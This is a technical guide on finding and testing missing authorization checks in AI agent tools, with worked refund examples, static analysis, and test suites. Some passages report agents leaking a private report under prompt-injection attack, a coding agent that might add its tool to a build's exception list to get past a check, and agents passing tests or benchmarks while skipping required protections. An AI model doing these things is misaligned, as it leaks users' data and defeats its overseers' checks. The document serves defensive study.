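AWS defines the middle levels by its own products, so a company with other tools has to work out its own equivalents. For missing checks, the biggest improvement is at level 4. At level 2, a new tool is protected only if a reviewer notices it, whereas at level 4 a new tool behind the gateway doesn't run until someone permits it. But AWS doesn't mention limiting MCP servers' outgoing network connections until level 5, so a company at level 4 may still have tools that can contact a payment provider directly.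 The scale covers only tools that agents use, so it leaves out the shop's nightly job.

### Agenra: a proved decision and a trusted caller

Agenra, the policy language from Shivakumar and colleagues, shows how much of a decision engine developers can prove correct. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs about the code. For calls that the core allows, the proofs establish that:

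- both the user's permission list and a separate list for the application cover every declared effect, and no permission exceeds its quota;
- an argument with an origin rule comes from the operation that the rule names, so identical text from another source doesn't qualify;
- a one-time approval, where the policy requires one, matches the exact call, and the core marks it as used before the tool runs.

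The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy, forwards each call to the core and then runs the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues have to trust that Python runs exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked. They also assume complete mediation, which means that every tool call goes through the core. The theorems would still hold if a mail tool never contacted the core, but its calls would go unchecked.

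The core also relies on what developers declare about each tool. In one experiment, a batch tool's registration omitted some of its effects, and the core allowed an undeclared deletion. `bulk_refund` could fail the same way if its developer declared one refund and the code paid fifty. The policy can also be incomplete. An early policy for emailing a report omitted the rule that the text must come from a step that removes private fields. Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured from their agent trials, and that policy allowed five with text from elsewhere. A guard they had written by hand rejected all five. Adding the missing rule to the policy fixed this.

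In the fixed attack trials without a guard, the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and the model Hermes in 1 of 20. Neither model sent it when either Agenra or the handwritten guard was in place. These small trials therefore show no security advantage for the proved core over a careful ordinary check.

Agenra may be more useful for policy changes, since one central edit can break many workflows. Of 51 test revisions, 21 kept every required workflow working. Agenra's checker certified all 21 and none of the 30 that broke a required workflow. A certified revision can still be unsafe, because raising a limit from one email to two breaks no workflow but permits a second email.

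### When the decision service is slow, stale or down

A remote decision service will sometimes fail to answer. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During an outage, the shop can either fail closed and make customers wait for refunds, or fail open and pay refunds of any size. If it fails open, an attacker who can overload the service can trigger those unchecked refunds at any time.

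*Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) describes a check that fails the call if it can't reach the policy engine. Baran writes for Cerbos, which sells such an engine, but cites similar guidance from the industry group CoSAI. For highly capable agents, CoSAI requires gateways to fail closed and to have a safe fallback, such as human approval or halting the agent. The shop could queue the refund for a member of staff.

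Failing closed everywhere is simple, but it can do harm when the blocked action is itself protective. It makes more sense to choose for each action:

| Action | If no decision arrives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Deny and queue for staff | The shop may not get the money back |
| Show a customer's order | Deny and offer a retry | A privacy leak is permanent |
| Search the public catalog | Allow and log | Anyone can see it anyway |
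| Lock an account after a suspected theft | Allow, log and alert staff | Delay may cost more than a mistaken lock, which staff can reverse |

The exceptions should be few, and any action without a setting should fail closed. The settings have to be stored in the application or a local copy, because the wrapper can't fetch them from a service that is down.

The wrapper needs to stop waiting for a slow service after a set time and treat the decision as missing. Repeating the request is harmless if the engine is stateless, like Microsoft's. Agenra deducts from a quota when it allows a call, so a retry after a lost reply could use up two permissions for one refund.

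Decisions can also be out of date. AWS says that policy changes take effect within a few seconds, so a running batch could still pay some refunds after someone adds an emergency policy to forbid them. Caching can extend the delay or apply a decision to the wrong request. CNOE outlines a gateway that caches Cedar decisions per identity. If the cache didn't also distinguish actions and arguments, an approval for an $80 refund could be reused for an $800 one.

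A change to a tool can make the policy out of date. If a developer renames the `amount` argument, a rule that reads the old name no longer finds a value. Baran recommends treating a missing value as a denial, but notes that this still causes an outage. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so the result depends on where the limit is. If the limit is in the permit, Cedar skips the permit and the refund fails. If the policy instead has a blanket permit and a forbid for large refunds, Cedar skips the forbid and the refund goes through. The shop should therefore write its limit into the permit.

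## Can code review and static analysis find a check that is not there?

A central policy has no effect on code that never requests a decision, so developers have to find that code some other way. Many teams rely on code review, in which a second developer reads a change before it joins the main program. The change that adds `bulk_refund` consists of a few working lines and a passing test. The reviewer has to notice that `bulk_refund` doesn't call `refund_allowed`. That call appears only in `issue_refund`, which the change doesn't touch, so the review tool doesn't show it.

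A reviewer who does suspect a missing check can't confirm it from the change alone. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) points out that calling a check missing is a claim about the whole application, because a line is unsafe only if nothing elsewhere has already restricted the caller. For example, the shop's dispatcher might check every refund before any tool runs.

Many developers also don't look for missing checks. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, in which only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that a generated function for updating profiles took the user's ID from the request instead of the session, so any user could edit any profile. The other 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

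### Rules that a reviewer or a build can apply

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question to answer about a change. Teams can replace it with narrower rules, some of which the build (the automated process that assembles and tests the program) can enforce:

| Rule | Effect on `bulk_refund` | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner must approve changes to tool files | An engineer who knows the refund rules reads the change | An owner's oversight; tools in other folders |
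| Each tool declares its effects, such as "moves money" | The author has to write "moves money", which tells the reviewer to look for the wrapper | A wrong or incomplete declaration |
| Only the wrapper's file may import the payment client | The build fails at the import | A helper that passes the client on; a direct web request to the provider |
| The build fails if a tool has no registered policy | The build fails until someone registers one | A registered tool that calls the client directly; scheduled jobs |

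The import ban is probably the most useful of these for the shop, because it makes a missing call show up as a forbidden import, an added line in a particular file that common linters for Python and JavaScript can reject.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends a CODEOWNERS file, which requires specific reviewers to approve changes to sensitive files such as build settings, deployment scripts and the files that steer coding agents. The shop should also include in the file its tools, its wrapper and the list of exceptions to the import ban. OWASP warns that coding agents often edit files outside the task and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss these edits. For example, a coding agent that can't get `bulk_refund` through the build might add it to the exceptions.

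### Searching for an unchecked route

If a permitted file contains a helper that sends refunds, other files can call that helper without breaking the import ban. To catch indirect routes like this, a program can search the whole application for violations of the path condition, which requires every route to a protected operation to pass through an allow decision first.

The program first draws a graph of the code. Each node is a place in the program, and each edge is a step that execution could take next, such as a call or one branch of an `if`. The graph for the original shop looks like this, with most steps left out:

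```
chat message   -> dispatcher
dispatcher     -> issue_refund
dispatcher     -> bulk_refund
issue_refund   -> refund_allowed
refund_allowed -> payments.refund     (allow)
refund_allowed -> return "denied"     (deny)
bulk_refund    -> payments.refund
nightly job    -> payments.refund
```

The program then ignores every edge that represents an allow decision and checks whether the payment request is still reachable:

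```
def unchecked_route(graph, entry_points, operation):
    queue = [[e] for e in entry_points]
    seen = set(entry_points)
    while queue:
        route = queue.pop(0)
        if route[-1] == operation:
            return route
        for target, is_allow in graph[route[-1]]:
            if not is_allow and target not in seen:
                seen.add(target)
                queue.append(route + [target])
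    return None
```

When the chat message is the only entry point, the function returns the route from it through the dispatcher and `bulk_refund` to `payments.refund`. If the shop adds the nightly job as an entry point, the function returns the shorter route from that job instead. A practical tool would therefore list every remaining caller of the payment client instead of stopping at the first.

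The method is exact for the graph it receives, because deleting the allow edges removes every route with an allow decision and no others. It visits each node at most once, so it is fast even when there are many routes. Once every refund goes through `run_protected`, deleting the wrapper's allow edge leaves no route to the payment client, and the function returns `None`.

The search also finds some checks that fail open. If the code catches a timeout and then pays anyway, the edge from the error handler to the payment isn't an allow decision, so it stays in the graph. But the search doesn't test whether the decision was for the same actor, operation and arguments as the action that follows. If `bulk_refund` checked only the first refund and then paid the whole list, the search would miss the error.

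### Results from Linux and web applications

Researchers developed much of this analysis on the Linux kernel, where hundreds of permission checks are spread over millions of lines. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger used a type checker to analyze the Linux Security Modules framework, whose developers had placed its authorization calls by hand. An object starts with the type "unchecked", an authorization call makes it "checked", and a controlled operation accepts only checked objects, so a missing call shows up as a type error. They verified complete mediation for operations on key kernel data structures, found some potential vulnerabilities, and showed that one was exploitable.

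That method needs a person to say which operations require a check. *AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) instead infers the rules from the code, on the assumption that mature software is mostly correct. For each known check, the tool collects the data accessed after it in different parts of the code and keeps the accesses those parts have in common. It then looks for other code that makes the same accesses without the check.

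File reads and writes had a common core of 22 accesses. The kernel's `read()`, `write()` and `readdir()` all called the permission check first, but `readv()`, which reads into several buffers at once, did not. Like `bulk_refund`, `readv()` was a multi-item version of a protected operation.

The tool inferred 84 rules from Linux and the Xen hypervisor and found eight true violations, seven of which the developers confirmed. Two of its eight high-priority reports were false alarms. Tan and colleagues inspected only 28 of the 293 lower-priority warnings, so the code may have contained more violations.

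Inferring rules from common practice fails when most of the code omits the check. In the first version of Safari MCP, two tools had the ownership check and about twenty didn't, so the inferred rule would have been wrong. The shop has one refund tool with the check and one without, which is too few to establish a common practice.

Web applications are harder because each one writes its checks differently, so Son, McKinley and Shmatikov (2011), in *RoleCast*, looked for conditions that end the request when they fail. Their tool grouped program files by user role, such as administrator or customer, and reported database changes that lacked a test used consistently elsewhere in the same role. It found 13 new vulnerabilities in 11 applications, with three false alarms. Son and colleagues also explain that taint analysis, which follows untrusted input to a dangerous operation, doesn't find these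 flaws because a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a table, may contain no user input.

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) also analyzed Linux. Starting from 196 known checks, it found 88 functions that wrap them, inferred which functions the checks protect, and examined the paths from user programs to those protected functions. The team reported 36 missing, inconsistent or redundant checks, and kernel developers confirmed 14. One confirmed gap let a program without the required administrator privilege influence the kernel's random number generator, which cryptographic software relies on. The developers decided not to fix nine others because they believed nobody could exploit them.

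The 36 reports came from about 2,000 groups of warnings, or one report for every 58 groups. The team were outsiders who reported only what they were fairly sure about, so the share of real errors may be higher. In the same year, *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019) reported 278 new missing-check bugs in Linux, a count that covers all kinds of security checks, not only permission checks.

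### Calls that an analyzer can't follow

These results depend on the graph, and some calls are hard to add to it. For example, the shop's dispatcher looks up each tool by name at run time (dynamic dispatch), so its code doesn't mention `bulk_refund`. When an analyzer can't determine a call's target, it can either draw an edge to every function of a suitable type, which adds false routes, or draw no edge, which leaves out real ones.

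Zhang and colleagues measured both effects by running PeX with three ways of resolving such calls in Linux's default configuration:

| How the analyzer resolves indirect calls | Calls resolved | Average targets per resolved call | Groups of warnings | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeX's own method, based on the kernel's interface tables | 86% | 3.6 | 1,135 | 21 |
| Every function of a matching type | 100% | about 10,000 | 1,885 | 21 |
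| Precise analysis of one system call at a time | 1% | 3.6 | 491 | 6 |

PeX's method works because the kernel lists its functions in tables, such as one table of operations for each file system. An agent's tool registry can serve the same purpose if it is a fixed list in the source code, because the analyzer can then read the dispatcher's possible targets from it.

Other calls are harder to analyze. With reflection, a program chooses a function by a name it builds at run time, perhaps from a settings file. A plugin may not be in the repository when the analysis runs. A remote tool, such as one on another company's MCP server, appears in the graph only as a network request. The cautious approach is to treat each such call as a protected operation, so that the search requires an allow decision before it. This will produce some false alarms, but the search won't miss a payment because it happens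 inside a call that nobody analyzed.

Static analysis can also report routes that never run. For example, the shop may have closed its wholesale business but left the code for it in place. Somebody still has to read the warning, and deleting the old code is often the best response.

### Checking that a tool uses its sandbox

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to agent tools, on the premise that a tool's description may be wrong. In the paper's example, a tool described as writing a file also sends usage data over the network.

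Their prototype makes two passes over the tool's code. The first finds every effect reachable from the tool's entry point, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. The second verifies that each effect goes through a sandbox, a small function that replaces the ordinary library function and checks a policy before acting. It also verifies that the tool passes the policy to the sandbox unchanged. If the analysis finds an effect outside a sandbox, the agent's program refuses the tool call unless the policy explicitly allows that effect. A tool whose developer forgets a sandbox therefore doesn't run, just as a tool can't make a payment if it bypasses the wrapper that alone holds the payment credential.

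The team tested this on one MCP server written in Rust, in three scenarios that each had an acceptable and a harmful variant. Analysis combined with sandboxes allowed all three acceptable variants and blocked all three harmful ones. Analysis without sandboxes also blocked the harmful variants, but refused one acceptable variant because it couldn't predict which folder the tool would write to. The test shows that the idea works, but six cases on one server are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

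Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use and which are harder to analyze than Rust. The analysis also stops at shell commands, databases and web APIs. For a remote tool, the user would need separate proof that the server runs the code the analyzer examined.

The prototype's sandbox restricts web API calls only by domain name, so it treats a lookup and a 5,000-dollar refund at the same provider the same way. The shop could use its own wrapper as the sandbox. The analysis would then verify that every payment goes through `run_protected`, which enforces the limit.

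### Language models as auditors

The graph search needs a list of protected operations, and most applications don't have one. A language model can often work out from the code what an operation does and who should be allowed to use it. Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 published access control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. The static analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, although Semgrep produced 6,398 other findings. A model-driven agent free to explore each repository found three of the flaws. It could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished.

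Their own system, ABSENTIA, uses the same model but first lists the application's endpoints, the functions that serve outside requests. For each endpoint, the model writes a rule that should hold, such as that only the account that owns an invoice may read it, and then tries to describe a request that would break the rule. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. Most of the gain came from taking the endpoints one at a time, which raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18 even without the second step.

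ABSENTIA produces a lot for reviewers to read, with an average of 77 reports per application. A second model confirmed 51% of the reports it sampled, while a human security reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. Results also vary between runs. On eight smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% were found in all five runs.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different error, in which a model treats an ineffective check as a working one. In one real application, an endpoint that deletes access tokens first calls a permission function to check whether the caller may do so. But the endpoint takes the description it passes to that function from the caller's identity instead of the stored token, so the function approves everyone. The model reported no flaw in this code and, when asked whether anything restricted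 the deletion, cited the ineffective check.

Their system, FLINT, therefore lets the model raise suspicions but not dismiss them. Only an ordinary program that traces where each value comes from can clear an access. The team compared it with other reviewers on 69 endpoints, each before and after a published fix:

| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Vulnerable version flagged and fixed one cleared |
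|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| The model alone, given the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |

*Averages over 35 repositories. All four reviewers used the same DeepSeek model.*

The two coding agents did better than FLINT here, and far better than the free-roaming agent that found 3 flaws in 30. The studies used different models and flaws, but the two agents probably did better mainly because Yang and colleagues told them which endpoint to examine. A team that wants an AI audit should therefore supply a list of tools and ask about each one separately.

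Even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms when gaps are rare. Suppose the shop has 40 tools, of which 0.8 lack a check on average, and Claude Code flags them at the rates in the table. It would flag about 0.7 unprotected tools and 4.8 protected ones, so roughly one flag in eight would be real. Carefully reading the five or six flagged tools is still much less work than reading all 40.

FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the team confirmed each with a working test on a local copy. In 40 cases the check was missing, and in 41 the code checked the wrong object. A search that only determines whether a check ran would miss those 41. FLINT's cautious approach also has a drawback, since it reported definite findings for 49% of the 786 request handlers in five complete applications. It ranks its findings by confidence, and only 5% of the handlers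 were in the top group.

### Missing checks in AI-written code

AI now writes much of the code that these methods examine, but there doesn't seem to be a published rate of missing authorization in AI-written software. The available figures cover security flaws in general. For example, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that access control and permission flaws made up 9.6% of the vulnerabilities that AI introduced. It concludes that AI's flaws come mainly from unsafe use of libraries and poor handling of input, not from permission bypasses. That may be right, but missing checks are harder to find than those flaws, so any count of known vulnerabilities probably understates how common they are.

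Omissions seem to be common when coding agents handle security tasks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the study's verification criteria but didn't achieve the task's security aim. In 52 of them, the agent introduced a new vulnerability. In the other 118, or 69%, it left out a protection or added an inadequate one. All 170 cases were known failures, so these figures don't show how often agents fail.

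The evidence on AI reviewers is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues weakened real fixes so that the original flaws returned, for example by making the code log a failed check and then continue. Of 31 such cases, Codex CLI flagged 30, Claude Code 27 and FLINT 24, while the model without access to the whole repository flagged 14. The test didn't separate AI-written code from human-written code, and the reviewers were again told where to look.

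OWASP advises teams not to accept an AI's approval in place of human review. An agent that reviews its own work may also repeat the assumption that caused the gap, such as that the dispatcher already checks refunds. The import ban doesn't have this weakness, because the build rejects the forbidden import no matter who wrote or approved it.

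## How do you test that a denied action never ran?

Code review and static analysis examine code without running it, whereas a test runs a tool and observes what it does. The obvious test of the refund limit requests 150 dollars and expects the answer "denied". This faulty version passes it:

```
def issue_refund(user, order, amount, recipient):
    payments.refund(recipient, amount)
    if not refund_allowed(user, order, amount, recipient):
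        return "denied"
```

If the code pays the customer before it checks permission, the customer gets the money even though the model receives a refusal. Few developers would write the steps in that order, but a framework can have the same effect by running its check after the tool. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls in several agent frameworks, lists CrewAI's guardrails and human review as running after execution. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this post-action denial, meaning that the system runs the action and withholds only the result.

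A payment can also go out after the tool returns "denied". The tool might put a job on a queue before its check fails, and a worker would still pay a minute later. A payment can also go out during an approval pause, as described earlier. In one of Khan's tests, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan's tests therefore record each effect at its commit point, after which the tool can't undo the action.

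### A test at the payment provider

For the shop, that point is the request to the payment provider, so the test counts requests there:

```
def test_refund_over_limit_is_never_sent(shop, provider):
    order = shop.add_order(customer="ana", total=200)
    before = shop.snapshot()

    result = shop.call_tool("issue_refund", user="ana",
                            order=order, amount=150, recipient="ana")
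    shop.run_background_work()

    assert result == "denied"
    assert provider.requests == []
    assert shop.snapshot() == before
    assert shop.pending_jobs() == []
```

`provider` is a small local web server that stands in for the payment company and records every request. A fake `payments` module would be simpler, but it would miss requests that a tool sends directly to the provider. The test environment should send all traffic for the provider's address to the local server and block other outgoing connections.

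`run_background_work` runs queued jobs and moves the test's clock past any scheduled ones until none are left. `snapshot` copies the shop's orders and balances but leaves out the decision log, because the denial should add an entry there. *AgentEval* (2026) also compares state before and after a request. When its simulated ticket system refused a request that named the wrong person, the two digests of the system's state were identical.

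The stand-in should accept every well-formed refund, however large, because a second safeguard can hide the failure of the first. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model that verified an airline agent's actions wrongly approved two changes, one that relied on a gift card with too little money on it and one that relied on a flight that didn't exist. The airline's simulated database rejected both, so both tasks scored as successes. A missing check could go unnoticed in the same way if the shop tested against a provider that caps refunds at 100 dollars.

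The test must also run the shop's real check. *Agent Security Evaluation*, a blog tutorial, offers a test wrapper that records each tool call as executed, rejected or blocked. Those statuses are useful, but the wrapper checks calls against its own list of allowed tools, so tests built on it would pass even if the production agent had no checks.

### The control

A test for zero requests also passes if the tool crashes on its first line or the test environment has no network. It therefore needs a positive control, an allowed call that must succeed:

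```
def test_refund_within_limit_is_sent_once(shop, provider):
    order = shop.add_order(customer="ana", total=200)
    shop.call_tool("issue_refund", user="ana",
                   order=order, amount=80, recipient="ana")
    shop.run_background_work()

    assert provider.requests == [refund("ana", 80)]
    assert shop.allowed() == [("ana", "refund", order, 80, "ana")]
```

The first assertion checks that exactly one request was sent, so it also catches a retry that pays the refund twice. The second checks that the wrapper's decision log contains an "allow" decision for the same user, operation and arguments. Without the second assertion, a tool with no security check would pass the control, because a legitimate refund produces one request whether or not the check runs.

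Controls also catch checks that refuse too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends accepting a change to a guardrail only if it blocks the forbidden effects, returns usable decisions and still allows a fixed set of lawful requests, such as routine refunds. The team should choose that set beforehand and reject any change that blocks a request in it, even if the change improves other results. In the paper's tests, one reviewing method with the model Qwen3.5-27B blocked every forbidden effect but rejected lawful requests in every repetition, so a suite that tested only denials would have passed it.

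### Correct outcomes without a check

Agent benchmarks often have the weakness that the log assertion is meant to fix. They compare the final state of a database with the expected one, so an agent that skips a necessary check can still pass if the action happened to be allowed. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, March 2026), a study from IBM Research, measured how often this happens. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking "made this morning". The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and the result is correct only because the customer was telling the truth.

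Their method starts from ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses language models to turn a company's written policy into guard code for each tool. For every call in a trace that changes the database, the method does the following:

1. It runs the guard code for that tool with the same arguments.
2. When the guard needs a fact, such as the booking date, it searches the agent's earlier tool calls for a lookup that returned it. Any equivalent lookup counts, but the customer's word doesn't.
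3. If it finds none, it records a latent failure, because the agent acted without the information the policy requires.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Between 85 and 144 of each model's 200 runs included a call that changed the database. In 8% to 17% of those runs, the agent skipped a needed lookup and still reached the expected final state. Agents most often failed to confirm that a new flight was available before changing a customer's flights.

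The measurement depends heavily on the program that searches the traces. One researcher labeled about 400 runs by hand and found latent failures in 7% of all runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17% to 20% because it often missed lookups that were in the traces. The main results use the Sonnet 4 code. The study covers only one benchmark, and any error in the generated guards carries over to the count.

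These figures describe agents that had to apply the policy themselves, so they don't measure how often in-code checks are missing. If `refund_allowed` looks up the order itself, it doesn't matter whether the model did. But a test of the code can also pass by luck. A test in which Ana refunds her own order passes even if nothing compares the order's owner with the user, so the suite also needs a case in which Ana claims an order that belongs to Ben.

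### Calling the tool without the model

These tests call the tool directly, with arguments the developer chose. A test that asks a model to make a forbidden refund may never reach the check, because the model may refuse first. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, three OpenAI models attempted a forbidden call in more than 99% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, so its runs could not show whether the check would have blocked the call.

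Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measured this problem across ten multi-agent applications. For each of 248 forbidden pairs of an agent and a tool, a language model wrote up to five requests meant to get the agent to use the tool. Agents attempted the forbidden call for only 23 pairs. For the other 225, the tests gave no direct evidence of whether the restriction would have blocked the call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require explicit evidence, such as a rejected attempt, before they count a restriction as tested; the absence of a call is not enough.

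*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) shows a good way to handle test runs in which the agent never attempts a forbidden call. In 20 runs, its researchers withdrew an agent's permission partway through a task. In 17 of them, the agent made further calls, 31 in all, and the system denied every one. The paper labels the other three runs, in which the agent made no further calls, "NO_EXPOSURE" instead of counting them as successes.

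Tests with a live model can still show what an agent does after a denial. In one experiment in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guardrail blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to complete the action the user had authorized. The guardrail also mistakenly blocked nine authorized actions, and the agent didn't recover in any of those runs. A live test should therefore allow the authorized action after a denial instead of requiring zero requests. If the model asks to refund 150 dollars, gets a denial and then correctly refunds 80, the test should accept the 80 and fail on anything else.

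### 144 cases from the registry

Hand-written tests have the same weakness as hand-written checks, since a developer who forgets one may forget the other. The shop can instead generate its tests from the tool registry, the list from which the harness loads its tools. Suppose the registry has 12 tools with protected operations, and calls can arrive by four entry routes: a chat, a resumed session, a batch or a background job. The decision service can fail to allow a call in three ways, by denying it, returning an error or timing out. That makes 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 cases, which fit in one function:

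```
@pytest.mark.parametrize("outcome", ["deny", "error", "timeout"])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", [chat, resumed, batch, job])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("tool", REGISTRY)
def test_no_effect_without_allow(tool, route, outcome, shop, outside):
    example = EXAMPLES[tool.name]
    shop.force_decision(outcome)
    before = shop.snapshot()

    route(shop, tool, example)
    shop.run_background_work()

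    assert shop.decision_requests != []
    assert outside.requests == []
    assert shop.snapshot() == before
    assert shop.pending_jobs() == []
```

`outside` records requests to every external service, because other tools send email or book deliveries. The first assertion fails if the call never reached the check, so an empty run can't pass. Another 48 control tests, one for each tool and route, set the decision to "allow" and check that exactly one effect occurs.

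`EXAMPLES` contains one legitimate call for each tool. If a developer registers a new tool without an example, the failed lookup breaks the build. Once the example exists, the tool gets its 12 cases and 4 controls. The original `bulk_refund` would fail all 12 cases because it pays without requesting a decision.

| Outcome | What the stand-in decision service does | Fault that the case reveals |
|---|---|---|
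| Deny | Answers "deny" | The tool never asks, or ignores the answer |
| Error | Returns an error | The code catches the error and carries on |
| Timeout | Stays silent until the wrapper gives up, then answers "allow" | A late approval starts the payment |

It is easy to leave errors and timeouts out of these tests. *Airlock* reports that CrewAI's hook before a tool call fails open on some errors, letting the call proceed. It also notes that under MCP, a server that receives a cancellation may ignore it and finish the work, so the test has to keep checking for the action after the wrapper stops waiting.

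Some cells need a different expected result. If the shop has decided that locking an account after a suspected theft should go ahead without a decision, the error and timeout tests for that tool should expect a lock and an alert to staff. Other cells may not apply, for example because no background job uses the tool. The suite should list these with a reason and not count them as passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' library has a similar third state, "unevaluated", for actions the check reached no verdict on, because counting them either way would distort the results.

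Forced decisions test whether the code obeys the policy, but not whether the policy is right, so the refund rules need their own tests. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists measures of how thoroughly tests cover access-control policies, their rules and the conditions inside those rules. For the refund rule, good condition coverage means testing a wrong customer, a wrong recipient and an amount of 100.01 dollars, each in an otherwise valid request. A refund of exactly 100 dollars should succeed.

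### Tools missing from the registry

A tool that isn't in the registry gets no tests. A developer could miss the registry by adding a function directly to one agent's tool list, or by writing a script that never involves an agent. All 144 tests in the suite would still pass.

Any test suite generated from a description can miss what the description leaves out. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's coverage method creates tests only for pairs of agents and tools that the application declares as allowed or forbidden, so an undeclared pair gets none. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses language models to turn written rules into access-control policies, and it originally derived its tests from the sentences of those rules. When its developers deliberately added random extra permissions to a policy, the tests didn't detect them, because no sentence mentioned those permissions. The developers had to extend the verifier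 to find permissions with no source in the text.

The remedy is a second list that doesn't come from the registry. The shop could build one from several places:

- the tools that each running agent actually offers its model, including those from MCP servers
- every function that can reach the payment client, according to the route search described earlier
- the scheduled jobs and administrator scripts in the deployment settings
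- every program that can read the provider's key

The build then fails if this inventory contains anything without a test or a written exemption. The second source would find `bulk_refund` even if nobody had registered it, and the third would find the nightly job. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter version of this check at run time. Its system examines the live database configuration for routes that could make a lasting change, and blocks the protected action if even one route is unclassified.

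Ordinary feature tests can also catch missing checks. If every test in the project uses the stand-in provider, a shared rule can fail any test that makes a payment request without a matching allow decision. The original test of `bulk_refund` would then fail on its first refund, whether or not the tool is in the registry.

### Removing the check on purpose

A suite can itself be faulty, for instance if the stand-in records nothing. Mutation testing looks for such problems by putting a small deliberate fault into a copy of the program, called a mutant, and running the suite on it. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes mutants of access-control policies that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, and others that test the default rule for requests no other rule covers. For missing checks, the faults belong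 in the code that enforces the policy:

| Fault put into the shop's code | Tests that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the `if` in the wrapper that stops a denied call | The 48 deny cases |
| Send the payment before requesting the decision | All 144 cases |
| Skip the wrapper's check in resumed sessions | The 36 cases for that route |
| Refuse every call | The 48 controls |
| Check only the first refund in a batch | None of the 144 |

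If deleting the `if` causes 44 failures instead of 48, one tool may have a second check, or its tests may not reach the protected operation. The matrix misses the fault in the last row because a forced denial applies to every item, so the batch stops at the first one. To catch that fault, the suite needs a mixed batch with an allowed refund followed by a forbidden one.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the method to the same ten applications in November. They created 1,084 mutants by changing which agents may use which tools, how agents hand over work, and what instructions they have. In 177 of the mutants, an agent could successfully make a call that the original application forbade. Four test suites differed in how many of these they caught:

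| Test suite | Mutants caught, of those that let a forbidden call succeed |
|---|---|
| Random 10% of possible tests | 40% |
| One or two tests per agent, in the style of a task benchmark | 50% |
| Tests of the agents nearest the entry point, in the style of a developer's smoke test | 56% |
| Full suite, with a test for every forbidden pair | 100% |

The full suite's 100% follows from the study's design, because a mutant counted only if some test in that suite could detect it. The useful result is how many mutants the other suites missed. Those suites stand in for common practice but weren't written by real teams, and all the tests went through one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Some mutants were missed only because the model didn't happen to make the newly permitted call, a problem the shop's direct tests would avoid.

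The smaller suites did even worse, at 19% to 28%, on mutants that removed a restriction. But the agent still couldn't use the tool in those mutants, so the figures in the table are a better guide to missed security faults.

### Changes between the check and the action

Another test changes the facts after the decision and before the payment. It can do this by replacing the wrapper's `decide` function:

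```
def decide_then_change(actor, op, args):
    decision = real_decide(actor, op, args)
    raw_args["amount"] = 5000
    return decision
```

If Ana requested 80 dollars, the provider should receive a request for 80 dollars or no request. The wrapper's `freeze` step should ensure this. A second version of the test changes the card stored with the order, which catches code that reads the card again after the check.

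Permissions can also change before an action runs, especially if it waits for approval or sits in a queue. To test for this, the test asks for a refund that needs a manager's approval, suspends the customer's account, has the manager approve the refund, and checks that no refund request is sent. The system in *Right to History* (2026) would pass this test because it repeats the permission checks after an action is approved. It also treats an approval that never arrives as a rejection.

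The suite should also cover queued work from a cancelled task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested an action that an agent had already scheduled. The action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that withdrew the permission centrally without notifying the component that performs the action. When that component was also set to refuse work under the old permission, it rejected the action in all four runs, including one after a restart. These were small simulations with no real provider, but the shop can copy the design by queuing a refund, cancelling the conversation, restarting the worker and counting the requests.

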